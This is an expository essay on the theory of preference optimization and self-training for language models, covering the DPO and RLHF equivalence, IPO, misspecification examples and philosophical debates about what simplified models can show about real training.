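# How far simplified theory supports claims about preference optimization and self-training

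## The training methods and the simplifications used to study them

Preference optimization is a stage of language-model training in which the model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Self-training trains a model on its own outputs, or on rewards computed from those outputs. Researchers often support claims about how these methods behave in real training with stylized results, which are theorems or calculations about a deliberately simplified model of training.

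One such result concerns two methods of preference optimization. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model, a network that scores answers, to human preferences. It then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO and argued that it implicitly optimizes the same objective as RLHF. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proved a version of this claim, showing that both methods produce the same trained model if the reward model and the language model can express the same reward functions, the language model can represent the best solution, and optimization is exact.

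The same team then compared the methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia, a family of small open language models. Both methods started from the same model, used the same preference data and took the same number of gradient steps. For the two-stage method, the team drew 25 summaries per prompt from the model, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the best and the worst. They used DPO's own loss for this step to rule out the optimizer as the cause of any difference in results. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage models had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than plain DPO's, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the team varied the amount of preference data.

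The theorem implies a gap of zero, so at least one of its assumptions must fail in the experiment. The first assumption nearly held, because the reward model was the same network with one extra layer. Nobody can check the other two for a real network.

The size of the performance gap between DPO and RLHF depends heavily on the test. Rafailov and colleagues, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), its usual reinforcement learning algorithm. A year later, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found PPO ahead in all its tests, from dialogue to competitive programming. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 13-billion-parameter models trained on identical data and found PPO ahead by only 0.7 points on average. PPO led by 2.9 points in coding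 but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness.

A more recent comparison, Li's *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), used a 1.5-billion-parameter model. An online reinforcement learning method scored 58.0% on grade-school mathematics problems, and DPO scored 49.1%. On harder mathematics, five methods scored within about half a point of each other. Li's online runs left out a penalty that the RLHF objective includes, so they provide little evidence about the equivalence. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data.

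### Language models and preference pairs

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token (Ji, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the first token has probability 0.5 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.2, the two-token answer has probability 0.1. The model therefore defines, for any prompt x, a distribution over complete answers y, written π(y | x), which researchers call the policy.

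Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good example answers. Preference training starts from the fine-tuned model and uses a frozen copy of it, called the reference policy or π_ref, to measure how far the model drifts. Developers then collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. The labels may come from people or from another AI model.

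To turn such labels into scores, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A difference of 2 gives about 88%, whether the rewards are 2 and 0 or 102 and 100. Fitting a reward model means choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable under this formula.

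*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) singles out two assumptions in the model. The first is that only the difference in reward matters. The second is that preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C. Human preferences violate both. Swamy and colleagues also say the model is not reasonable for data pooled from many raters, but like nearly everyone in this literature, they use it for most of their analysis.

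### The RLHF objective

The second stage of RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward of answers that the policy generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, weighted by the positive number β. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), in nats if the logarithm is natural. If the reference policy gives each of two answers a probability of 50% and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the policy gives any probability to an answer that the reference never produces, the divergence is infinite.

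A smaller β makes the optimal policy favor the higher-reward answer more strongly. If the first of the same two answers has reward 1 and the second has reward 0, the policy that maximizes the objective with β = 1 gives the first answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the value in Li's DPO runs, it gives that answer more than 99.99% of the time.

The penalty is used because the reward model's score only approximates the quality of an answer. Training maximizes this score, called the proxy reward, while the quality it should represent is called the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty by saying that it keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the answers. In practice, PPO or a similar algorithm samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.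 Data sampled from the current policy are called on-policy.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. For each pair, it computes the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's for both the preferred and the rejected answer, then adjusts the policy to raise the first ratio relative to the second. The adjustment is larger for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training, so it takes less compute and is simpler to run than PPO. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and the Tülu models among those trained with DPO or a variant of it.

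DPO still uses a reward, defined implicitly as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference policy's. DPO fits this reward to the labels through the Bradley-Terry formula. Rafailov and colleagues derived the expression by solving the RLHF objective for its best policy and then rearranging the solution to get the reward, which relies on several of the simplifications listed below.

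Online variants of DPO, like the one in the summarization experiment, generate fresh pairs from the model and have a reward model or another judge label them. RLHF therefore differs from offline DPO in two ways, the separate reward model and the on-policy data, and a comparison that changes both cannot show which one caused a difference in results.

### Forms of self-training

The simplest form of self-training fine-tunes a model, or its successor, on text the model generated. Repeating this over generations without fresh data can lead to model collapse, a loss of diversity or accuracy. A more selective form generates many answers and trains the model only on those that pass a check, such as having the correct final result in mathematics.

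Other forms also take the reward from the model. A self-rewarding model grades its own answers, and the grades are used to build preference pairs for the next round. A DPO-trained model can instead rank new answers by its implicit reward, as in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024). There is some evidence that this reward contains usable information. Swamy and colleagues sampled several answers from a DPO-trained model and picked the best by a DPO implicit reward, and the win rate rose. A separate reward model still ranked the answers considerably better. Reinforcement learning can also reward a model directly for confidence in its own answers.

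SPIN, a self-play variant, treats the human-written example as the preferred answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues proved that with a linear loss in place of SPIN's usual logistic one, the expected update equals that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Because the probabilities of all answers sum to one, the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over the model's own samples, is zero, so the term for the model's own attempts drops out. The result requires no assumptions about the network, but it holds only on average over samples and only for the linear loss.

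### The recurring simplifications

Eight simplifications appear again and again in the theory of these methods, usually several at a time.

- Unlimited data, or the infinite-data limit: the learner sees the exact distribution of prompts, answers and preferences. This removes sampling error.
- Exact optimization: the learner finds the best parameters available to it. This removes the path that gradient descent takes and the places where it stalls.
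- Realizability: the model class contains the ideal solution. This removes the limits of a finite network. When realizability fails, the class is misspecified.
- The tabular case: every answer to every prompt has a free parameter of its own. This removes generalization, the way that training on one answer also changes the probability of similar ones.
- Linear models on fixed features: a score is a weighted sum of features that never change. This removes the learning of new internal representations.
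- Gaussian inputs or errors: the quantities follow the bell curve. This removes skewed distributions and frequent extreme values.
- Independence of error and quality: the reward model's mistakes have no connection with how good an answer is. This removes, for instance, a reward model that errs most on excellent answers because it saw few of them.
- Training run to its limit: the calculation describes the state that training approaches after infinitely many steps. This removes early stopping, although real runs often end after one or a few passes through the data.

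A linear-Gaussian model combines linear relations with normally distributed quantities, and its solutions are exact formulas. Some of the other terms vary in usage. For example, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes unlimited data in its definition of exact optimization.

Some of these assumptions are much further from practice than others. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token answers, so a table with one parameter for each would be far larger than a network with billions or even trillions of parameters. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that the original derivation of DPO assumes such a table. Unlimited data and exact optimization are easier to relax, because a theorem can include error terms instead. Yang, Zhang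 and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, do this for a variant of DPO, allowing a sampling error proportional to 1/√N for N preference pairs, an average optimization error, and a small shortfall from realizability. They still assume the Bradley-Terry model.

### Why researchers simplify

Nobody can derive the policy that a real training run will produce, because it depends on billions of interacting parameters, the order of the data and when the run stops. Experiments can measure the outcome, but changing the method usually alters several things at once. In a model simple enough to solve, a researcher can drop one assumption, keep the rest, and see which conclusion no longer holds.

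Shi and colleagues studied the equivalence of RLHF and DPO by keeping unlimited data and perfect optimization and varying only realizability, meaning whether the reward model and the policy can represent their ideal solutions. If both can, the two methods perform equally well. If only the policy falls short, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and in some cases strictly better. If only the reward model falls short, the order reverses, because DPO doesn't use the faulty reward model. If both fall short, either method can do better.

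They then tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, with an existing harmlessness scorer standing in for the true reward. When they weakened the policy by freezing the first half of the network, RLHF outperformed online DPO. When they weakened the reward model by training only its last part, online DPO did better. The theory predicted the direction correctly both times, but it made no prediction about the size of the gap, and one small model is a narrow test. The paper also cites earlier and larger experiments in support, but these are weaker evidence because their results were already known when the theory was written.

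A simplification can also hide an effect. Shi and colleagues note that RLHF and DPO need equal amounts of data if the reward and the logarithm of the policy are both linear in fixed features of the whole answer. This is no longer true when the model generates an answer token by token. In their two-token example, the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. A reward model can exploit that sparsity, and its error falls roughly as k log d / n for n preference pairs. DPO has to fit a policy whose first-token probabilities also reflect what may follow, which mixes the reward with the reference policy and destroys the sparsity. Its error is therefore at least of order d / n once n is large. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, the second rate is about 14 times the first, ignoring constants.

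In a test on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs from a publicly available safety dataset, the separately trained reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarce. The token-by-token model predicts a difference in this direction, but the simpler linear model would not have.

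## What a simplified model can show about a real system

Shi and colleagues proved their result for answers two tokens long. More mathematics about two-token answers won't show whether the result also holds for a language model that writes paragraphs. Economists and biologists face the same difficulty with their own models, and most of the philosophical debate about it concerns examples from those fields.

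### Credible worlds

*Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) starts from two well-known economic models. One is George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which only the owners know how good each car is. Suppose that quality, measured in money, is spread evenly from zero upwards, and that a car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer. At a price p, owners offer only the cars that are worth p or less to them, so the average quality on sale is at most p/2. Buyers therefore value the average car at no more than 3p/4 and refuse to pay p. This happens at every price, so nobody trades, although every car is worth more to the buyers than to its owner.

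The other is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation in cities. Coins of two kinds occupy some of the squares on an 8 × 8 board. The player sets a rule, say that at least a third of a coin's neighbours must be of its own kind, and moves each coin that breaks the rule to the nearest empty square where it would meet it. Sharply segregated neighbourhoods form even under such a mild rule. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same result.

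Sugden argues that deduction alone can't support the claims Akerlof and Schelling wanted to make about real markets and cities. Akerlof proved that hidden information stops trade under assumptions that include two types of trader whose valuations differ by half. If the conclusion keeps every assumption, it is a theorem that makes no claim about the world. Dropping the assumptions requires an inductive leap, much like expecting segregation in Cleveland after seeing it in Baltimore and Detroit.

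Sugden describes three forms of this inference from a model to the real world, where the model is one in which a cause produces an effect. In an explanation, researchers see both the cause and the effect in the real world and infer that the cause produces the effect. In a prediction, they see the cause and expect the effect. In an abduction, they see the effect and infer the cause. Shi and colleagues were testing a prediction when they froze half of GPT-2 Large and checked whether RLHF would do better. Using their theory to account for the gap that Swamy and colleagues had already measured would be an explanation, which is riskier because other causes could have produced the same gap.

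Sugden argues that inferring something about a real system from a model is safer when the model describes a credible world, one that could be real given what people know about how things work. The model's assumptions must fit with each other and with known causes, as events in a realistic novel must, but they needn't describe an actual place. Sugden admits he has only a few criteria for credibility. He also suspects that the sense of similarity behind all induction is a fact of human psychology that nobody can rationally justify.

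*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) points out that this leaves a lot to the judgement of experts, whose standards differ between fields. Credibility is also a weak test for theories of training. A tabular policy that chooses among three answers is entirely possible, since anyone can train one, but it is a poor guide to a network that generalizes.

### Models that show only what is possible

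A model can more easily show a way in which something could happen than identify the mechanism that did produce it. Philosophers call the first a how-possibly explanation and the second a how-actually explanation. Suzuki and Sugawara build on the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff, who argued that even a model with no resemblance to the world can weaken a belief of the form "Y cannot happen without X". Schelling's model weakens the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, but it doesn't show what caused segregation in Detroit.

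Suzuki and Sugawara apply the idea to language models. Some linguists hold that children could not learn grammar without innate constraints specific to language. If a language model learns a grammatical pattern without such constraints, that counts against the claim that they are necessary, even if children learn the pattern differently.

Fumagalli objects in *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015) that defenders of this view never specify which properties of a model let people learn from it. Fumagalli argues that people learn about a real system from such a model only if they add information about that system. This objection is stronger against some claims than others. The two-token example is enough by itself to refute the claim that RLHF and DPO always need equal amounts of preference data. But to conclude that DPO needs more data in practice, one also has to know that real rewards are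 sparse in the way the example requires, which the example can't show.

### When the missing details don't matter

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, set a much higher standard. They argue that a highly simplified model explains real behavior when someone can show that the details it leaves out are irrelevant. Their main example is a model of fluids in which particles hop around a hexagonal lattice. Real fluids look nothing like this, but averaging over many particles reproduces how momentum varies in a curve across a pipe when fluid flows through it smoothly.

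A mathematical procedure called renormalization explains this. It repeatedly replaces each small group of sites with an average, which discards fine detail. Systems that end up at the same fixed point form a universality class and behave alike at large scales. The procedure also shows what these systems share, in this case local interactions, conservation laws and symmetry.

Lange, in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015), replied that if membership of the same class lets the lattice explain the fluid, it should also let the fluid explain the lattice, which no physicist would accept. Lange also argued that belonging to the class is itself a feature the model and fluid share, although Batterman and Rice had denied that shared features do the explaining. McKenna defends Batterman and Rice's account in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, answering that what needs explaining is a pattern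 across many different systems, and that neither the lattice nor any single fluid explains the other.

Whoever is right about explanation, the lattice model is safe to use because the details it leaves out have been shown not to matter. Theories of preference training rarely include such a demonstration. For example, a proof that assumes Gaussian errors doesn't usually come with a proof that the shape of the error distribution makes no difference.

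### Robustness analysis

Without such a proof, a researcher can change the assumptions and see whether the result stays. The biologist Richard Levins called the outcome "truth at the intersection of independent lies". Weisberg, in *Robustness Analysis* (2006), turned the idea into a procedure:

1. Find a property that a group of different models share.
2. Identify the common structure that produces it.
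3. Interpret that structure as something in the world.
4. Look for conditions under which the result fails.

Comparing different models that share a structure and a property yields the conclusion that if a system has that structure, then, other things being equal, it will show that property. Weisberg thinks a varied enough group of models can also give good reason to believe that a real system showing the property has the structure.

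Finding the same result across several models doesn't support the assumptions they all share. Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!*, give the example of weights joined by springs on a frictionless surface. Varying the stiffness of the springs may show that some behavior persists, but it doesn't make the absence of friction more believable. Similarly, showing that a result about preference training holds for every choice of β in a model with unlimited data gives no more reason to expect it with small datasets.

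In *Robustness Redux*, Odenbaugh poses a dilemma for robustness analysis, which replaces a doubtful assumption to see whether the result still holds. If the replacement is true, the researcher can derive the result from it without robustness analysis. If the replacement is another idealization, the original worry remains. In *Buyer beware* (2011), Odenbaugh and Alexandrova concluded that robustness analysis is a method of discovery, not confirmation. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defend it as a source of support, but they must answer the objection that models built in one tradition are rarely independent of each other.

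Fuller and Schulz offer a way out of the dilemma in *Idealizations and Partitions*, arguing that robustness can confirm a result when the idealizations together cover the space of possibilities. A theorem with an error term comes close to this. The bound that Yang and colleagues proved for their variant of DPO applies to every number of preference pairs N, so it covers a developer's dataset whatever its size. But no similar set of idealizations covers all the ways a network can generalize from one answer to another.

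Robustness analysis also relies on being able to replace an assumption without changing the rest of the model. Rice argues in *Models Don't Decompose That Way* that scientific models seldom separate into an accurate part and a harmlessly false part, because the mathematics depends on the distortions. In linear-Gaussian models, for example, the exact solution depends on linear relations keeping normally distributed quantities normal. Removing either linearity or normality often leaves no formula to compare with the old one, so a researcher has to turn to simulation or experiment. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, also think that philosophers have too idealized a picture of how scientists remove idealizations, and that other practices can justify inferences from a model.

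### Learning mechanics and its critics

Machine learning has an advantage over economics here, because researchers can look inside the system they are modelling. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the update rule of a neural network is known exactly and that anyone running the training can record every weight and gradient. The difficulty is that billions of these quantities interact.

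Simon and colleagues propose a "learning mechanics" modelled on physics. Solvable cases, such as networks whose layers are all linear, would serve as the hydrogen atom does in quantum mechanics. Limits such as infinite width would resemble treating a gas as having infinitely many particles. They want the theory to describe aggregate quantities such as the loss, and they prefer accurate predictions of average behavior to worst-case guarantees. They also want experiments to verify every major development, and theorists to state where a result stops applying. They accept assumptions about the weights for now, but want someone to eventually derive them from the training process.

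Critics doubt that much deep learning theory meets these standards. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained of "mathiness", meaning mathematics that impresses or confuses readers instead of clarifying. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training algorithm. The paper included a proof that Adam converges on convex problems, which have no misleading local minima, although it was mainly concerned with neural networks, whose training problems are not convex. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, but developers kept using Adam.

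Simon and colleagues concede that developers still find their training methods largely by trial and error, that theory has little part in everyday practice, and that networks generalize better than classical theories can explain. They propose that theories should agree closely with measurements, which would rule out theorems that are only decorative. Applied strictly, this requirement would also rule out the two-token example, which refutes a general claim but doesn't closely predict any measurement. A possibility result has to refute a relevant claim, while a quantitative theory has to make numerical predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

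### Predicting a scaling exponent

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that passes a demanding test of this kind. A language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data. Researchers had measured the exponent many times, but according to the paper, no earlier theory could be used to calculate it for a modern language model trained on real text.

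The derivation uses two properties of the text. The first is the uncertainty about the next token given the previous n tokens. As n grows, this uncertainty falls towards a limit, and the difference shrinks as n^(−γ). The second is the strength of the correlation between tokens n places apart, which shrinks as n^(−β).

A model trained on P tokens sees those correlations through sampling noise of order P^(−1/2). It can detect a correlation at distance n only if n^(−β) exceeds the noise, so the longest usable context is

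n* ≈ P^(1/(2β)).

If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its remaining error comes mostly from the context it can't yet use. Putting n* into the formula for uncertainty gives

loss − floor ≈ (n*)^(−γ) ≈ P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, the team measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141 ± 0.025. Doubling the data should therefore cut the excess loss by about 12% on TinyStories and 9% on WikiText.

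The team then trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on increasing amounts of text from each dataset, along with LLaMA-style models on TinyStories. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the margins of error over most of the range on TinyStories and all of it on WikiText. The theory also implies that the loss curves for different context lengths should fall onto a single curve after rescaling by γ and β, and they largely did. A direct check was also consistent with the assumption of fast learning within the usable context. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the error from poor use of the available context fell faster than the overall loss.

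The team fitted no parameter to the scaling curve, but of the two inputs, γ depends more on the models than β does. The team got β by counting token pairs in the text. There are far too many possible contexts to get γ by counting, so the team estimated it from the losses of the best-trained models at different context lengths. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ does describe the text. The WikiText correlations follow two different power laws, and the team used the one for short distances, where the usable context of its models lay.

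That usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, while commercial models have context windows of 100,000 or more. The prediction and its test appeared in the same paper, so outsiders can't tell which choices came before the results. Even so, the test could have contradicted the theory in many ways. But the theory is about learning to predict text, so it doesn't directly support theories of preference training.

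### Questions to ask of each result

These arguments suggest five questions for any stylized result about preference optimization or self-training.

- **Does the theorem concern possibility, direction, threshold, rate or size?** A possibility result gives one case in which something happens. A direction result says which of two quantities is larger, and a threshold result says where behavior changes. A rate describes how a quantity grows or shrinks with data or training, and a size is an actual number. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted a rate. Their formula leaves out the constant in front, so it doesn't give the loss itself.
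- **Did the prediction come before the data?** A theorist who already knows the outcome can choose assumptions that lead to it, even without meaning to. A fresh experiment is better evidence, especially if another team runs it.
- **Can anyone measure the assumption in real models?** Researchers can count correlations in a text or test whether reward errors follow a bell curve, but they can't test realizability. Where measurement is possible, they can also compare the conditions in a study with those in practice, as an audit of model-collapse research has done.
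- **Would a rival theory predict the same thing?** An advantage for RLHF over DPO, for example, could come from a misspecified policy, sparse rewards or on-policy data. Even a theory with no merit has an even chance of guessing which of two methods will win, but it is unlikely to guess an exponent to within a few hundredths on two different texts.
- **Does the conclusion survive when the assumption is relaxed?** The direction of an effect may persist with finite data while its size shrinks to almost nothing. It matters which assumption the researcher relaxes, because a result can withstand a dozen changes to harmless assumptions and fail at the first change to the one that produced it.

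## Results that assume unlimited preference data

The best-known theoretical result about preference optimization is that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy. This result assumes that the learner knows exactly how often people prefer any given answer to any other. The derivation is short, and it's easy to see where each assumption enters.

### Deriving the DPO loss

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

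Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

summed over all possible answers y. Rafailov and colleagues start from a solution that researchers in reinforcement learning already knew:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

This policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z, the normalizer, makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

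r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

To check that π* really is the best policy, substitute this expression for r(y) in the objective. The reference policy cancels, which leaves

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*.

The solution is hard to use directly, because Z is a sum over every answer the model could give. DPO gets around this with the Bradley-Terry model, in which only differences in reward matter. Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

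r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β log(π*(y₁) / π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π*(y₂) / π_ref(y₂)).

DPO puts the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of π* and chooses the parameters θ that make the observed labels most probable. With y_w for the preferred answer in a pair and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

L(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π_θ(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)))].

Leaving out Z loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that each family of such functions has one member of the form β log(π / π_ref), and DPO searches among those members. Z also cancels when people rank several answers at once.

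### What the equivalence requires

The DPO loss treats preference learning as a classification problem, and with unlimited data the best classifier predicts the true probabilities. If a fraction p of people prefer y₁ to y₂, the exact solution satisfies

π(y₁) / π(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

RLHF reaches the same ratio in two stages. Its reward model learns that r(y₁) − r(y₂) = log(p / (1 − p)), and the closed-form solution turns this difference into the factor on the right. To find the best policy for the true reward, both methods need two conditions besides unlimited data, realizability and exact optimization. The first is that some finite reward function explains every preference probability, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The second is full support, which means that the reference policy gives every answer some probability and the comparisons link every answer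 to the others.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward is finite. In that case both methods fit the same wrong reward, so their agreement is no evidence that either has found a good policy.

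An example from the same paper shows why support matters. Suppose three answers are equally likely at the start and the dataset compares only the first two. The loss fixes the ratio between those two and leaves the third answer's probability unconstrained. If the ratio should be 4 to 1, a policy with probabilities of 80%, 20% and 0% fits the data as well as one with 4%, 1% and 95%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues made this point about their own method, but it also applies to DPO, whose loss likewise depends only on ratios. Theorems about coverage replace the all-or-nothing support condition with a quantitative one.

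### A majority becomes a near-certainty

The formula for the exact solution has a surprising consequence at the values of β that developers use. Take two answers that are equally likely at the start, 80% of people preferring the first, and β = 0.1. The optimal odds are

(0.8 / 0.2)^(1/0.1) = 4^10 = 1,048,576 to 1.

One person in five prefers the second answer, yet the policy that maximizes the objective gives it about once in a million samples. Both methods lead to this policy. The rewards of the two answers differ by log 4, or 1.39. Moving all the probability to the first answer raises the expected reward by 0.69 and moves the policy 0.69 nats from the reference, but the objective subtracts only a tenth of that distance as a penalty.

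With β = 1, the policy would give the first answer 80% of the time, matching the share of the population that prefers it. With β = 0.1, even a 55% preference produces odds of 7.4 to 1 in favor of the preferred answer.

The million-to-one figure describes training run to its limit, but it is easier to reach than it sounds when answers are long. The log-probability gap between the two answers has to grow by 13.9 nats. If each answer has 100 tokens, this happens when every token of the preferred answer becomes about 7% more likely and every token of the other becomes about 7% less likely. Whether a real run gets there depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, which don't appear in the formula.

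### Unanimous preferences

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues objected that the KL penalty stops working when everyone prefers the same answer. The preference probability p is then 1, so the odds p / (1 − p) are infinite, and the Bradley-Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite reward gap. No finite penalty can offset that gap, so the optimal policy never gives the rejected answer, whether the penalty weight β is 0.1 or 1,000.

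Truly unanimous preferences may be rare, but small samples often make preferences look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three random labellers will all agree with each other 52% of the time, and a single label is unanimous by definition. On a dataset with one label per pair, the loss of a sufficiently flexible policy has no minimum, and training can keep lowering it indefinitely by pushing the probabilities of rejected answers towards zero. The assumption of unlimited data therefore makes DPO look safer than it is, because training on the true 80% figure would stop at a finite ratio between the two answers' probabilities.

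RLHF should have the same problem, since its reward model is trained on the same labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it suffers less in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which therefore underfits and never reaches the extreme values.

Their own remedy changes the objective. They consider a general family in which the policy maximizes

E[Ψ(p(y preferred to y′))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

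where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the distribution μ that supplied the comparison data, and τ plays the part of β. If Ψ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) and preferences follow Bradley-Terry, this is the RLHF objective again, because Ψ then equals the difference in reward. That function goes to infinity as p approaches 1. The team replaced it with Ψ(p) = p, which never exceeds 1, and called the result identity preference optimization (IPO). In place of DPO's logistic loss, IPO has a squared one:

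E[(log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)) − 1/(2τ))²].

Widening the gap between the two log-ratios always lowers the DPO loss, but it raises the IPO loss once the gap exceeds IPO's target of 1/(2τ).

In the unanimous case with two equally likely answers, the preferred answer wins 75% of the time against a random draw from the pair, if drawing the same answer counts as a coin toss. The other answer wins 25% of the time. IPO gives the preferred answer a probability of σ(0.5/τ), which is 51% for τ = 10, 62% for τ = 1 and 99.3% for τ = 0.1. For the 80% preference and τ = 0.1, IPO's odds for the preferred answer are about 20 to 1. These odds are only roughly comparable with DPO's million to one, because τ weighs the penalty against win probabilities, while β weighs it against log-odds.

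Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference on a toy problem with three answers and one consistent label for each pair. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the winning answer at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. The experiment checks the algebra, since its policy was as unrestricted as the one in the theorem.

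Gopalan and colleagues later included both methods in a comparison on language models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The model's score rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 31.7% with IPO. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro, the scores were nearly equal, at 46.6% with DPO and 47.2% with IPO. For two smaller models, they measured how often the model gave the better answer a higher probability. DPO did better than IPO in three of four tests on familiar kinds of data, and IPO did better in three of four tests on unfamiliar ones. One would expect this pattern if DPO overfits, though the team wasn't testing that explanation. DPO's failures were also much milder than in the theory, where it ignores the penalty completely.

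*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO keeps the ratio of two answers' probabilities close to the reference ratio, but doesn't keep either probability close to its reference value. When comparisons are scarce, as they usually are, many policies minimize the loss equally well, and some are far from the reference.

### More data does not repair misspecification

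A larger dataset brings the learner closer to the true preference probabilities, but it doesn't help if the policy cannot represent them. Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which DPO has unlimited, clean data and finds the exact minimum of its loss, yet still makes the model worse.

There are three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of the answers are proportional to

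e^θ for A, e^(−θ) for B, and 1 for C.

At the start θ = 0, so each answer has a probability of one third. A higher θ makes A more likely and B less likely. Since B is the best answer, θ should fall.

Now suppose that almost all the comparisons in the dataset are between A and C. People prefer A to C 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. In this policy the implicit reward of A exceeds that of C by exactly βθ, so DPO matches the data by setting θ = 1/β. This is positive, and B becomes less likely although hardly any of the data concerned B. For β = 1, the exact solutions are:

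| | True reward | Start | Nearly all comparisons A against C | All three pairs equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 33% | 67% | 21% |
| B | 3 | 33% | 9% | 48% |
| C | 1 | 33% | 24% | 31% |
| Expected reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.17 |

The result depends on the proportions of the comparisons, so collecting ten times as many in the same proportions would not change it. If the A–B and B–C pairs are equally common, DPO moves θ in the wrong direction once A–C pairs make up more than about 65% of the data. A reward model with a separate score for each answer would learn the true differences from either dataset, and RLHF would then lower θ.

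DPO minimizes a sum of errors, one for each pair of answers, each weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. Each error measures how far the preference probability implied by the policy is from the true one. If the policy can match all the true probabilities, every error can be zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, the weights determine which errors it makes.

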